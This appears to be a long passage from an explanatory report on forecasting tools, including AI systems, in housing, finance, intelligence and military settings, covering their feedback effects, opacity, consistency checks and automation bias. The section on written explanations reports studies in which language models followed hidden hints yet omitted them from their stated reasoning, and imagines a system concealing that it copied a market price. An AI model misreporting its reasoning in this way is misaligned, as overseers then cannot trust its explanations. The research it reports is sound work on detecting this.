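The company buys the most houses when its estimates are too high. In the case shown in the last row, an investor who checked the tool on a random sample of houses would find an average error of $10,000 and would not expect losses nearly six times those in the row above.

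Real owners don't know the exact value of their houses, and many will accept less for a quick sale, so the example exaggerates. But Barton said on Zillow Group's 2021 call with investors that the company had bought from only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer, which he presented as a failure to serve customers. Such a low rate also left a lot of room for selection, although it doesn't prove that the sellers who accepted were the ones with overvalued houses.

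The company had to make offers quickly, which made it harder to find out what the owner knew about the house. Amit Seru and three colleagues had already identified this difficulty in a December 2020 working paper, according to Stanford's business school. A company that buys houses must move fast enough to attract owners who need cash, but still value each house accurately enough to earn a return.

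Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the median error of its public price estimates as 2.65% for houses already on the market and 7.26% for others. An error of 7.26% on a $387,600 house, the average price at which Zillow sold, is about $28,000, and half of the errors would be larger. Zillow may have had better information when it made its offers, but a typical margin of a few percent would leave little room for errors of this size.

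Selection alone can't explain Zillow's results in 2021, because it should reduce profits fairly steadily and the results swung widely. Barton told investors that the business was designed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead it made 5.8% in the second quarter, when prices rose faster than forecast, and the company expected it to lose 5–7% in the fourth. He blamed forecasts that were wrong in both directions, and added that it would be naive to treat the pandemic and the unusual housing market as one-off events. A shortage of renovation workers made things worse by forcing the company to hold houses for longer.

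The accounts also suggest that better forecasts might not have saved the business. The part of the company that included Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021, and write-downs on houses made up less than half of that, $408 million. It had lost $320 million in 2020 but sold far fewer houses, so the loss per house sold was similar in both years, at about $60,000 in 2020 and $57,000 in 2021. Barton said the business could be consistently profitable only at a large scale, and that errors in the price forecasts made it too risky to grow that large.

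### Forecasts that change the outcome

People who read a forecast of an attack or a bank failure can change what happens. By contrast, Zillow's forecasts misled the company about houses it was going to buy, but they probably had little effect on what those houses were worth.

Suppose a military base faces a 60% chance of attack if nobody gives a warning. The higher the forecast, the more the army reinforces the base, so that the true probability is

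$$p = 0.6 - 0.5q$$

where q is the forecast. A forecast of 60% brings the risk down to 30%. If the army faced many such cases, the tool would look badly overconfident, although its warnings had halved the number of attacks. This is a self-defeating forecast. The only forecast that would match the true risk is 40%.

A self-fulfilling forecast works the other way. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a published forecast of failure frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, so that

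$$p = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

Publishing the 10% forecast raises the risk to 18%. The forecaster notices the withdrawals and publishes 18%, which raises the risk to about 24%. The cycle repeats until the forecast and the risk are both 50%. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, but it has caused most of the risk. No accuracy score would reveal this, because a score compares the forecast with what happened, not with what would have happened if the forecast had not been published. Estimating that requires a causal forecast of the effect of publishing. Xu and colleagues list feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems researchers still need to solve.

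### RYAN

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn of an American nuclear attack. The programme became known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes it in detail. The US government released a censored version of the report in 2015, after a 12-year campaign by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group. The group considers the report much more substantial than two earlier CIA reports.

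The model compared the combined military, economic and political power of the two countries. It used 40,000 weighted pieces of data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top leadership, reportedly received the results monthly.

The model fixed American power at 100. The experts thought that the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, have a comfortable margin at 70, and be in danger below 40. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45.

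The model's output measured relative strength, not the probability of an attack. KGB analysts linked the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it got far enough ahead. The Board thought that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. The model may therefore have been roughly right about the balance of power while its users were wrong about American intentions, a mistake that more data on factories and missiles would not have corrected.

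In 1981 the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the new US government was preparing for war, and made intelligence about a possible attack the top priority. The programme also involved KGB officers abroad, who had to look for signs of war preparations. In the United States, these included movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of expensive jewellery and rare paintings.

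In February 1983 KGB headquarters ordered its offices in NATO countries to report every two weeks, whether or not they had anything new. None of the London officers who reported on politics believed an attack was imminent. Their office still sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow, and two of the officers thought the office was partly to blame for Moscow's fears.

An invented example shows why such reports are dangerous. Suppose an analyst in Moscow starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is coming. Ten offices each report a worrying sign that is twice as likely before an attack as at other times. If the reports are independent, the analyst should multiply the odds by two for each one:

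$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999} \times 2^{10} \approx 1$$

The probability rises to about 50%. But if the offices would have found something worrying anyway, because headquarters expected it, their reports contain no information and the probability should stay at 0.1%. The analyst cannot tell from the text of a report which case applies. The KGB is not known to have made this calculation, and it is unclear how much the officers' reports affected the computer model. But leaders who received both the reports and the model's output could easily have seen them as separate warnings that agreed.

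A forecasting system could mistake repetition for independent confirmation if its agents read ten articles that all repeat one official's claim, or if the client's own forecast has leaked to the press and returns as news. Telling the system to search for signs of an attack can also skew the evidence it collects. It would be safer to ask for evidence both for and against an attack, and to trace each claim to its origin.

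RYAN could have become self-fulfilling if Soviet preparations had led NATO to prepare too, because KGB officers would then have reported NATO's preparations as signs of an attack. In November 1983 NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put air forces in Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did not respond. The Board thought the officers had made the right decision, but by instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet behaviour might mean.

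Sources disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. A CIA analysis from December 1983, quoted by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was "playing up" the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 reached much the same conclusion and treated Soviet statements about the danger as propaganda. In 1990, the Board disagreed, believing that at least some Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid. It relied partly on evidence that was not available in 1984. One of its sources was Oleg Gordievsky, who had been second in command of the KGB's London office before he defected. The National Security Archive also concludes that the war scare was real.

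The Board did not regard its account as final, and it was more cautious about the computer model than about Soviet fear of an attack. It suspected that a numerical model would have appealed to Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers. But it found the model's influence on the Politburo unclear and knew of no military plans tied to the model's results. RYAN is therefore good evidence that a warning system can encourage reports that seem to confirm its warnings, but much weaker evidence that a computer nearly started a nuclear war.

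The Board mainly criticised the American estimates for settling on one explanation for Soviet behaviour. It wanted analysts to set out a few possible explanations, with a rough probability for each and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. Although an analyst in 1984 could reasonably have thought propaganda was the most likely explanation, even a fairly low probability that the Soviet fear was real would have justified caution, because a provocative exercise might then have led to war. The same reasoning underlies the decision threshold, but here the safer action was to do less.

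### Predicted unrest and crackdowns

Today's conflict forecasts could provoke violence on a smaller scale. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme told The Economist that predictions of unrest will tempt some regimes to crack down in advance, whether or not the predictions are right. He gave no example, but a forecast of protests in a particular city would give an insecure government a reason to arrest the organisers.

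When a government arrests people because a tool has forecast protests, the arrests may prevent the protests. The forecast is then self-defeating, but the government can claim that it worked. The arrests may instead anger people who would otherwise have stayed at home and lead them to protest, which makes the forecast self-fulfilling. The people in prison have suffered in either case, and a developer who only checks whether protests took place will miss that harm.

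If a model learns from records such as ACLED's, which include government crackdowns, a crackdown that its own forecast encouraged could also make the city look more dangerous in later forecasts. To detect this, the developer would have to record who received each forecast and what they did with it.

Scognamillo also warned that forecasts can draw unwanted attention to people who have just become vulnerable. One precaution is to publish less detail. The International Organisation for Migration released its forecast of displacement in Somalia on a coarser map than its models could produce. This makes it harder for an armed group to find displaced families, but also for a local charity that wants to help them. Giving the detailed map only to trusted users would be better for the charity, provided that the charity is one of them and nobody leaks the map.

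### When many investors use similar forecasts

In finance, acting on a good forecast usually makes it unprofitable. If many funds correctly conclude that a $48 share is worth $49, their purchases will push the price to $49. This hurts funds that buy late but helps the market, because the price becomes more accurate. But if the funds all make the same mistake, their trades make the price less accurate.

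Suppose 100 funds value a share, each with an error that has a standard deviation of 10%, and the market price settles at the average of their values. The error in the price then has a standard deviation of

$$s = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of each fund's error, N is the number of funds and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out and s is 1%. If the correlation is 0.75, s is 8.7%, so the 100 funds together are hardly more accurate than one alone.

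Real funds' errors may be less similar than those of Li, Li and Cong's four Claude models, because the models all came from one company and had no access to news. Some of the similarity is unavoidable, since every forecaster will miss the same surprises. Funds that use different models, private data and human analysts should make more varied mistakes, but funds that buy forecasts from the same vendor may make nearly identical ones without knowing it.

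Similar rules for selling can do more harm than similar valuations. Suppose ten funds own the same share, and each would push the price down by one percentage point by selling. All ten use a tool that recommends selling once the price has fallen by 3%. Bad news takes 3% off the price, all ten funds sell, and the total fall is 13%. If each fund instead had a different threshold, at 3%, 6%, 9% and so on up to 30%, only the first would sell, and the total fall would be 4%. The tool would seem to have been right to each fund in the first case, because the price kept falling after it recommended selling.

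Investors had this problem long before language models. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 23%. Many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling share-index futures by a simple formula as prices fall. Each institution had a sensible reason for using it, but their selling added to the downward pressure on prices. Economists still disagree about how much of the crash it caused.

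Investors herd when they copy others instead of relying on their own information, but they can also act alike for other reasons. Suppose three investors each receive a private tip about a share, and each tip is right 70% of the time. The first two receive good tips and buy. The third receives a bad tip, but sees the other two buying and infers that they probably received good ones. Two good tips and one bad one still leave a 70% chance that the share is a good investment, so the third investor also buys. Later investors will reason in the same way, even though the first two tips could both have been wrong. In a real market, the price rises as people buy, which gives the third investor a reason not to copy the others.

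A language model may be less prone to copying other investors than a fund manager who is afraid of missing a rally or of having to explain to a boss why other funds did better. However, an experiment that gave each model a different private tip would test only whether the models copy each other. A hundred funds that run the same model on the same news could all sell in the same minute without watching one another. A fund can limit its own borrowing and positions, as its duties to clients may require, but it can't easily find out how many of its competitors are about to make the same trade.

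## Opacity and what decision makers can check

An official who receives a forecast of a 20% chance of a coup often can't find out how the tool arrived at it. This opacity has three main causes. The data or the method may be secret, the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, or the explanation given with the forecast may have little to do with how the tool produced it. In each case, people who rely on the forecast can still check some things.

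### Secrecy

An intelligence agency may be unable to show a minister the intercepted call behind a forecast, and a vendor may refuse to show a fund its prompts and training data. Even published research leaves gaps. Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 benchmark papers, some of which didn't describe the software built around the language model. None of the eight papers about agents reported what the system cost to run.

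The minister can ask an official with the right clearance to inspect the evidence for her. She can also ask how old the evidence is and whether one source accounts for most of the forecast. A fund manager can test a vendor's tool without seeing inside it by sending it a few hundred questions, recording each answer before the outcome is known, and comparing the tool's Brier score with that of a simple base-rate forecast. The contract should require the vendor to announce changes to the model, because otherwise the test results may describe a version that is no longer in use. The questions can also be sensitive, since a fund that asks about the same takeover every hour reveals to the vendor what it is thinking of trading.

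### Complex models

The logistic regression in Nemkova's conflict study had 11 inputs, and anyone could read the weight it gave to each. A large language model contains billions of numbers, and no single one of them represents troop movements or the price of bread. An analyst who could see all of them still would not know why the model gave a forecast of 20%.

The analyst can instead change what the model receives and see how the forecast moves. Suppose a tool gives these probabilities of an attack:

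| Reports the tool receives | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither report | 10% |
| Troop movements only | 30% |
| Embassy evacuation only | 20% |
| Both reports | 50% |

The report of troop movements adds 20 points if the tool receives it first and 30 if it receives it second, an average of 25. The evacuation report adds 10 or 20, an average of 15. The two averages add up to the whole rise of 40 points. Each average is called a Shapley value, and a technique called SHAP uses these values to explain a model's outputs. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) lists SHAP among the methods that could help intelligence analysts. With 20 reports there are over a million combinations, so the software can try only a sample. The result also shows only what moved the forecast, not whether the reports were true or whether the model gave them too much weight.

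An analyst can also test a tool by making changes that should not affect the forecast, such as putting the same articles in a different order. Xu and colleagues note evidence that language-model forecasts can be sensitive to small changes in the input. Running each version several times helps distinguish the effect of the change from the usual variation between runs. If reordering the articles still moves a forecast from 20% to 35%, the analyst should treat either number as a rough guess.

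### Why a written explanation is weak evidence

A language model can write two clear, confident pages of reasons for almost any forecast. Officials may reasonably trust such a forecast more than a bare number, but they can test the reasons by asking the tool to justify 60% when its forecast was 20%. If the memo for 60% is as convincing as the one for 20%, neither is much evidence for its number.

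In some systems the explanation can't match the forecast, because the software changes the number after the model has written the explanation. Bridgewater's correction, for example, turns 80% into 92%. An agent's explanation for the 80% doesn't account for the added 12 percentage points, and if the 80% was an average of ten agents' forecasts, perhaps none of their explanations supported that figure either.

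Researchers have also tested whether models' stated reasons are the real ones. In 2023 Miles Turpin and three colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then often chose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave other reasons for it. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers examined mentioned the pattern.

Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that reason at length before they answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's mentioned it 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so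 length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

These tests used quiz questions and models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages may not hold for a current forecasting system. But the same problem can easily arise in forecasting, because a market price is a kind of hint. A system could move its forecast to match Polymarket and then explain the change by citing troop movements, without mentioning the market. The AI in the Financial Times test on Fed decisions did mention the market trackers it used, but another system might not. Xu and colleagues add that an agent can reach a conclusion its earlier steps don't support, and that this is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody yet knows the right answer.

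An explanation is still useful because an analyst can check its claims, such as whether a quoted speech took place and whether the base rate and arithmetic are correct. When a model mistook an academic programme called MATS for a trucking show, anyone who read its explanation would have noticed the mistake. A bad explanation is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a forecast than a good one is to trust it.

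### Consistency checks

Some errors are visible before the outcome is known, because probabilities have to fit together. The simplest check uses an event and its negation:

$$P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$$

Suppose a tool gives a 60% chance that a ceasefire will hold until June and, when asked separately, a 55% chance that it won't. The second answer implies a 45% chance that it will hold, 15 points below the first, so at least one of the answers is wrong by 7.5 points or more. Someone who used both forecasts as prices to buy a $1 contract on each outcome would spend $1.15 and get back only $1 whatever happened.

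Other checks work the same way. A coup by December can't be less likely than a coup by June. If a tool puts the chance of a blockade at 30%, and the chance of oil above $150 given a blockade at 50%, it should put the chance of both at 15%.

In 2024 Daniel Paleka and colleagues built software that generates such sets of related questions and measures how much money a trader could make from a forecaster's contradictions. The language models they tested did contradict themselves, and those with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. This makes the check attractive for long-range questions, such as one about 2040, because decision makers can't wait for the outcome needed to calculate a Brier score.

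Passing the negation test proves little by itself, since a tool that always answered 50% would pass every time. A vendor could also have its software ask both questions and rescale the answers, so that 60% and 55% became 52% and 48%. The answers would then add up to 100% even if the model could not predict whether the ceasefire would hold. The test is best at exposing crude faults. It would have caught the problem with GPT-5.2 in Nel's study, because a model that reports confidence in its chosen answer can give 95% to both an event and its negation.

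A minister's staff can run this test in an afternoon. They should ask the two questions in separate sessions so that the model can't subtract its first answer from 100.

### When two tools agree

Two forecasting tools can agree because they rely on the same source, even when their own research differs sharply. Suppose both give 90% of the weight to a prediction market's price of 30% and the rest to their own research, which puts the chance of an attack at 10% for the first tool and 60% for the second. Their final forecasts would be 28% and 33%. Officials and investors often look for a second opinion, and they could mistake this agreement for independent confirmation.

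$$0.9 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 28\%$$

$$0.9 \times 30\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 33\%$$

The estimates from the two vendors' own research differ by 50 points, but the client sees only 28% and 33% and concludes that two independent systems agree. That difference is the most useful thing either vendor could have told the client. ForecastBench showed that some AI forecasts closely follow the market prices in their prompts, so it is sensible to ask vendors for a forecast made without those prices.

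Two tools can also rely on the same news report. If both tools' forecasts of an attack drop from 40% to 15% when the client removes one article, the client has one piece of evidence for an attack, not two. Comparing the tools' lists of sources will reveal some of these cases.

A single tool can also count the same fact twice. According to i24NEWS's *Israeli AI tool tracks likelihood of US strike on Iran*, a public website called StrikeRadar combines flight data, aircraft movements and breaking news into a live probability of an American strike. Its creator, a product manager with no formal training in coding, built it in six hours with the help of a language model. Unusual refuelling flights are one of the signs it tracks. If journalists report the same flights, the score could rise twice for one event. The creator is more open than many vendors about what goes into the score, but a list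 of inputs doesn't show whether the software accounts for this overlap.

### What Directive 203 requires

US intelligence agencies already have rules on what an analyst must disclose about a judgment. These are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the rules to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which led Congress to demand standards in 2004.

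The directive requires analysts to use fixed words for probabilities. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale for Britain. It comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for British analysts.

| US range | US term | UK range (approximate) | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Up to 5% | Remote chance |
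| 5–20% | Very unlikely | 10–20% | Highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | 40–50% | Realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% | Likely or probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 80–90% | Highly likely |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain |

PHIA prefers words because most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. An AI forecast starts as a number, so turning it into a word loses information. A 1% and a 3% chance of an attack both become "almost no chance", although a commander whose threshold is 2% should act only on the second. The US directive requires the words but doesn't forbid adding a number, and giving both would be better for an AI forecast.

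Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in that estimate, which depends on how solid its basis is. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but an analyst might also give a 50% chance to the survival of a government she knows almost nothing about. To avoid confusion, Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But it never defined the levels of confidence, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies and analysts use them inconsistently. Britain rates confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the information, the quality of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the situation is. If a tool outputs only a probability, the reader can't tell how solid the basis for it is.

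The directive has nine standards of tradecraft. An AI forecast can meet some of them easily and others only with an analyst's help.

| Standard | Can an AI forecast meet it? |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | Partly. It can list them, but an analyst has to consider motives and deception. |
| Express and explain uncertainty | It can give a probability. Explaining its confidence is harder. |
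| Separate information, assumptions and judgments | Only if the developer designs it to, and someone checks. |
| Consider alternatives | Yes, cheaply and in large numbers. |
| Be relevant to the customer | Only if someone asks the right question. |
| Argue clearly and logically | It can write a clear argument, which may not be the real basis of the forecast. |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Partly. A change may come from news, a new model version or chance. |
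| Be accurate | Yes, where there is a good record on similar questions. |
| Use visual information where appropriate | Yes. |

To meet the standard on accuracy, analysts should be precise about the likelihood, timing and nature of an event and should not avoid difficult judgments. The standard suits forecasting tools well because a well-written forecasting question already requires both.

McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, examined the standards on assumptions and alternatives. One of his examples is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who ran red lights, drove the wrong way down a one-way street and then stopped at the roadside. An AI tool that summarised this as "evasive" driving would replace the facts with an interpretation. To meet the standard, it would have to quote the facts, label evasion as an inference and cite a source for what evasive driving looks like. If a later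 report showed that someone else was driving, it would have to revise its conclusion. He thinks AI tools may well be able to do this, but his paper describes what a test should look for and doesn't report the results of one.

He also wants the directive to state that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own judgment and be able to explain it. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief recommends that analysts record the data a tool received, the prompts and their reason for choosing the model. This would be an easy improvement, since nobody can repeat the forecast without the prompt and the model version.

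ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a separate directive, has since made some of this policy. Agencies must design AI, where relevant, so that staff can meet Directive 203, and must make it auditable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject its findings. People who receive data that AI produced or substantially influenced must be told, for example by a watermark, unless secrecy or security prevents it. That exception may be hard to avoid, but it means some recipients may not know that AI was involved. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to unmodified AI that anyone can use free of charge on the same terms, so it would mostly not cover an analyst's use of a free forecasting website. Federal News Network describes a standard on citing open sources that does cover commercial services that use AI.

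### The Turing Institute study

In Britain, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned a study of how to tell senior officials about AI's uncertainty. Hughes and colleagues carried it out at the Alan Turing Institute between June 2023 and January 2024. They reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts and other officials. In a later exercise, 16 senior officials discussed a simulated election threat, using made-up outputs from an AI system that sorts material into categories.

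Hughes and colleagues found that the officials examined the AI's results much more closely than they typically examine other sources of intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause. All were uncomfortable with results nobody could interpret and wanted other intelligence to confirm them. They considered the AI useful for deciding what to investigate, but not enough by itself to justify a high-stakes decision.

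A few asked for more technical detail, such as how the developers had trained the model. They came to dominate the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One admitted knowing little about AI and said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." So more technical information can leave some ministers less able to challenge a forecast.

The study used only one scenario, and it involved a classification system, so it didn't test forecasts directly. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. No comparison group received the same results from a human source, so it is hard to say how much of the extra scrutiny was due to AI.

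The researchers recommended plain language in the main assessment, with technical details available on request and optional expert briefings just before important decisions. They also wanted training, a formal accreditation scheme for AI systems and official guidance on wording. Under their proposal, analysts would reduce a model's many test results to two measures, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to a single confidence rating for the assessment. A single rating would be easy to read but could hide what a minister needs to know. For example, a tool that never predicts war would score very well on both measures, because wars are rare.

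The public response was modest. In an April 2024 press release, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, the UK's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to consider the findings carefully. In March 2025 PHIA published its explanation of uncertainty and a set of common standards, but neither mentions AI. Under the standards (PHIA, 2025), analysts should keep a fully referenced copy of each assessment and record their methods, which could cover an AI forecast. There may be secret guidance that goes further. In the Turing Institute's own later work with SCSP, Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend that analysts treat the outputs of several models as data points to compare, not as finished intelligence.

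*Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, claims that most intelligence analysts still get little training in what AI outputs represent. It argues that analysts need to know enough to judge the results, but not how to build the tools.

### The London Whale

A simple model can also mislead people who could have examined it. In 2012 the American bank JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that borrowers will default. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on the losses in March 2013.

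JPMorgan measured its risk with value at risk (VaR), here the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20. In January 2012 these trades helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit. At the end of the month the unit responsible adopted a new model that cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million, so the limit no longer restricted its trading. Over the first quarter the portfolio's face value, net of offsetting positions, tripled to $157 billion.

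The new model ran on Excel spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to another by hand. The bank's own inquiry found a mistake in a formula that measured how much rates had changed. The formula divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the correct result is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%, but the spreadsheet would give 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. The mistake probably halved the volatility the model measured. It is unclear how much of the fall in VaR the mistake caused, because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways.

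Nobody needed special expertise to understand that formula. The bank's reviewers had approved the model despite knowing about the manual copying, and a lower VaR suited the traders. People inside the bank also ignored measures that showed greater risk. The unit broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. When another model estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a risk manager dismissed the results as "garbage". The estimate was very close to the actual loss.

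A simple record of how often daily losses exceeded the reported VaR could have shown that the figure was too low, without anyone opening the spreadsheet. If the true VaR was twice the reported one and daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the reported figure on about 21% of days instead of the expected 5%, or about ten times in 50 trading days instead of two or three. Such a record is reliable only if someone other than the traders values the positions. The traders at this bank had valued theirs too favourably, and the bank later had to add $660 million of losses to its first-quarter results.

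### Human judgment is opaque too

People can't always explain their own judgments correctly either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. A general who feels that an enemy is bluffing may be no better at identifying what gave him that impression. Analysts can rerun a model with one report removed to see whether its forecast changes, but they can't do the same with a general.

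This is a good argument for judging people and machines by their results. Suppose a tool that gives no explanation has a Brier score of 0.12 on 500 past questions about takeovers, and an analyst who explains her forecasts well scores 0.18 on the same questions. A fund that trades on takeovers should give more weight to the tool, because it would lose money by insisting on an explanation.

The argument is weaker for questions such as whether a nuclear-armed state will attack its neighbour. There are too few past cases to score anyone properly, so officials have to rely mainly on the evidence and the reasoning. Even where a record exists, it can't show whether the current case resembles the earlier ones. A tool may have been right about hundreds of takeovers, but if its explanation of the latest forecast mentions a competition law that the government has just repealed, the fund manager should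 look into that before buying any shares.

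## Automation bias and the limits of human review

Human review can catch a forecasting tool's mistakes, as when a fund manager notices that a forecast relies on a repealed law and stops the trade. Armies, ministries and funds hope that having a person examine the output before anyone acts on it will make a fallible tool safe. But reviewers also accept bad forecasts and reject good ones, and their changes can make an accurate tool less accurate.

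### Automation bias, justified reliance and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different judgment. Suppose a tool gives a 5% chance that rebels will attack a border post this week, but the duty officer has a reliable report, too recent for the tool to have used, that rebel artillery is moving towards the post. If she sends no reinforcements because the forecast is only 5%, she is showing automation bias. If she has no such report and the tool has been well calibrated on hundreds of similar posts, her reliance on it is justified even if the attack comes.

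Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. An officer would make this mistake by no longer reading a well-calibrated tool's forecasts because it gave a low probability to one attack that happened.

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both lead to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile systems misidentified aircraft. Crews had followed established practice and left the systems on automatic settings, and three people died. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the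 plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by moving troops after a false alarm despite good evidence that the district is quiet. In an error of omission, a person misses a danger because the tool didn't flag it. Human review is better suited to catching errors of commission, because a false alarm gives the reviewer something to examine, whereas a failure to warn of an attack does not.

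### Horowitz and Kahn's experiment

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice from a machine. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They practised five times without time pressure and learned after each attempt whether they were right. In the ten real rounds that followed, they had ten or seven seconds and could see only part of the aircraft's identifying features.

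After each answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right. Participants in a control condition got no advice and kept their first answer.

Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI by their knowledge, familiarity and experience, and found that reliance on the AI rose and then fell as background increased. People with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and more appropriate reliance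 among those who know a lot.

The rates alone don't show this, because they measure how often people followed the advice, whether or not they were right to. In the practice rounds, participants got only 2.65 out of five right on average, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow a system described as extensively tested. The 25% rate might therefore reflect justified reliance, and the 20% rate too little reliance.

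Another result supports their interpretation better. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at deciding when to switch. The share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one, rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%.

The experiment is only loosely relevant to forecasts. Participants could check many of the recommendations against the picture, whereas an official can't check a 20% chance of a coup until the deadline has passed. Participants also had seconds to choose between "friend" and "enemy". A minister may have days, can ask for a second opinion, and can adjust a forecast of 20% to 15%. The effect of the adviser's description probably does apply to forecasts. People relied more on advice when told that the adviser was well tested, so a vendor's claim of "superhuman" accuracy could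 easily have the same effect on a client.

### Cadets and numerical forecasts

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
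|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer | 516 | 1,592 |
| Person switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Person rejected the AI's right answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, but just as likely to reject good advice. The percentages for both errors understate the problem, because each is a share of all disagreements, including those in which that error was impossible. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups. The cadets' rate suggests that the AI was wrong in about 240 of their 516 disagreements and right in about 275. They rejected 229 of those correct answers, more than 80%.

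This looks like strong algorithm aversion, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply have trusted their own first answer. It is also unclear how much of the difference between the groups military training explains. The cadets did much better during practice (77% correct, against 52%), although the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a language model. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it can't show whether cadets would notice a threat that the AI had missed.

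*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) tested something closer to the way an analyst uses a forecast. In an online study, 69 people made numerical forecasts in a game about running a city, received advice, and could then revise their forecasts. When the advice came from two AI systems, participants gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight in their revised one. Someone who first said 90 and then saw 150 from both systems would typically have moved to about 130. Participants trusted the advice far more than the cadets did, perhaps because people find it easier to move part of the way towards advice than to admit that they were wrong. Whether they trusted it too much depends on how accurate the advice was. The sample was small, and the stakes were much lower than in a war.

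### The argument from human review

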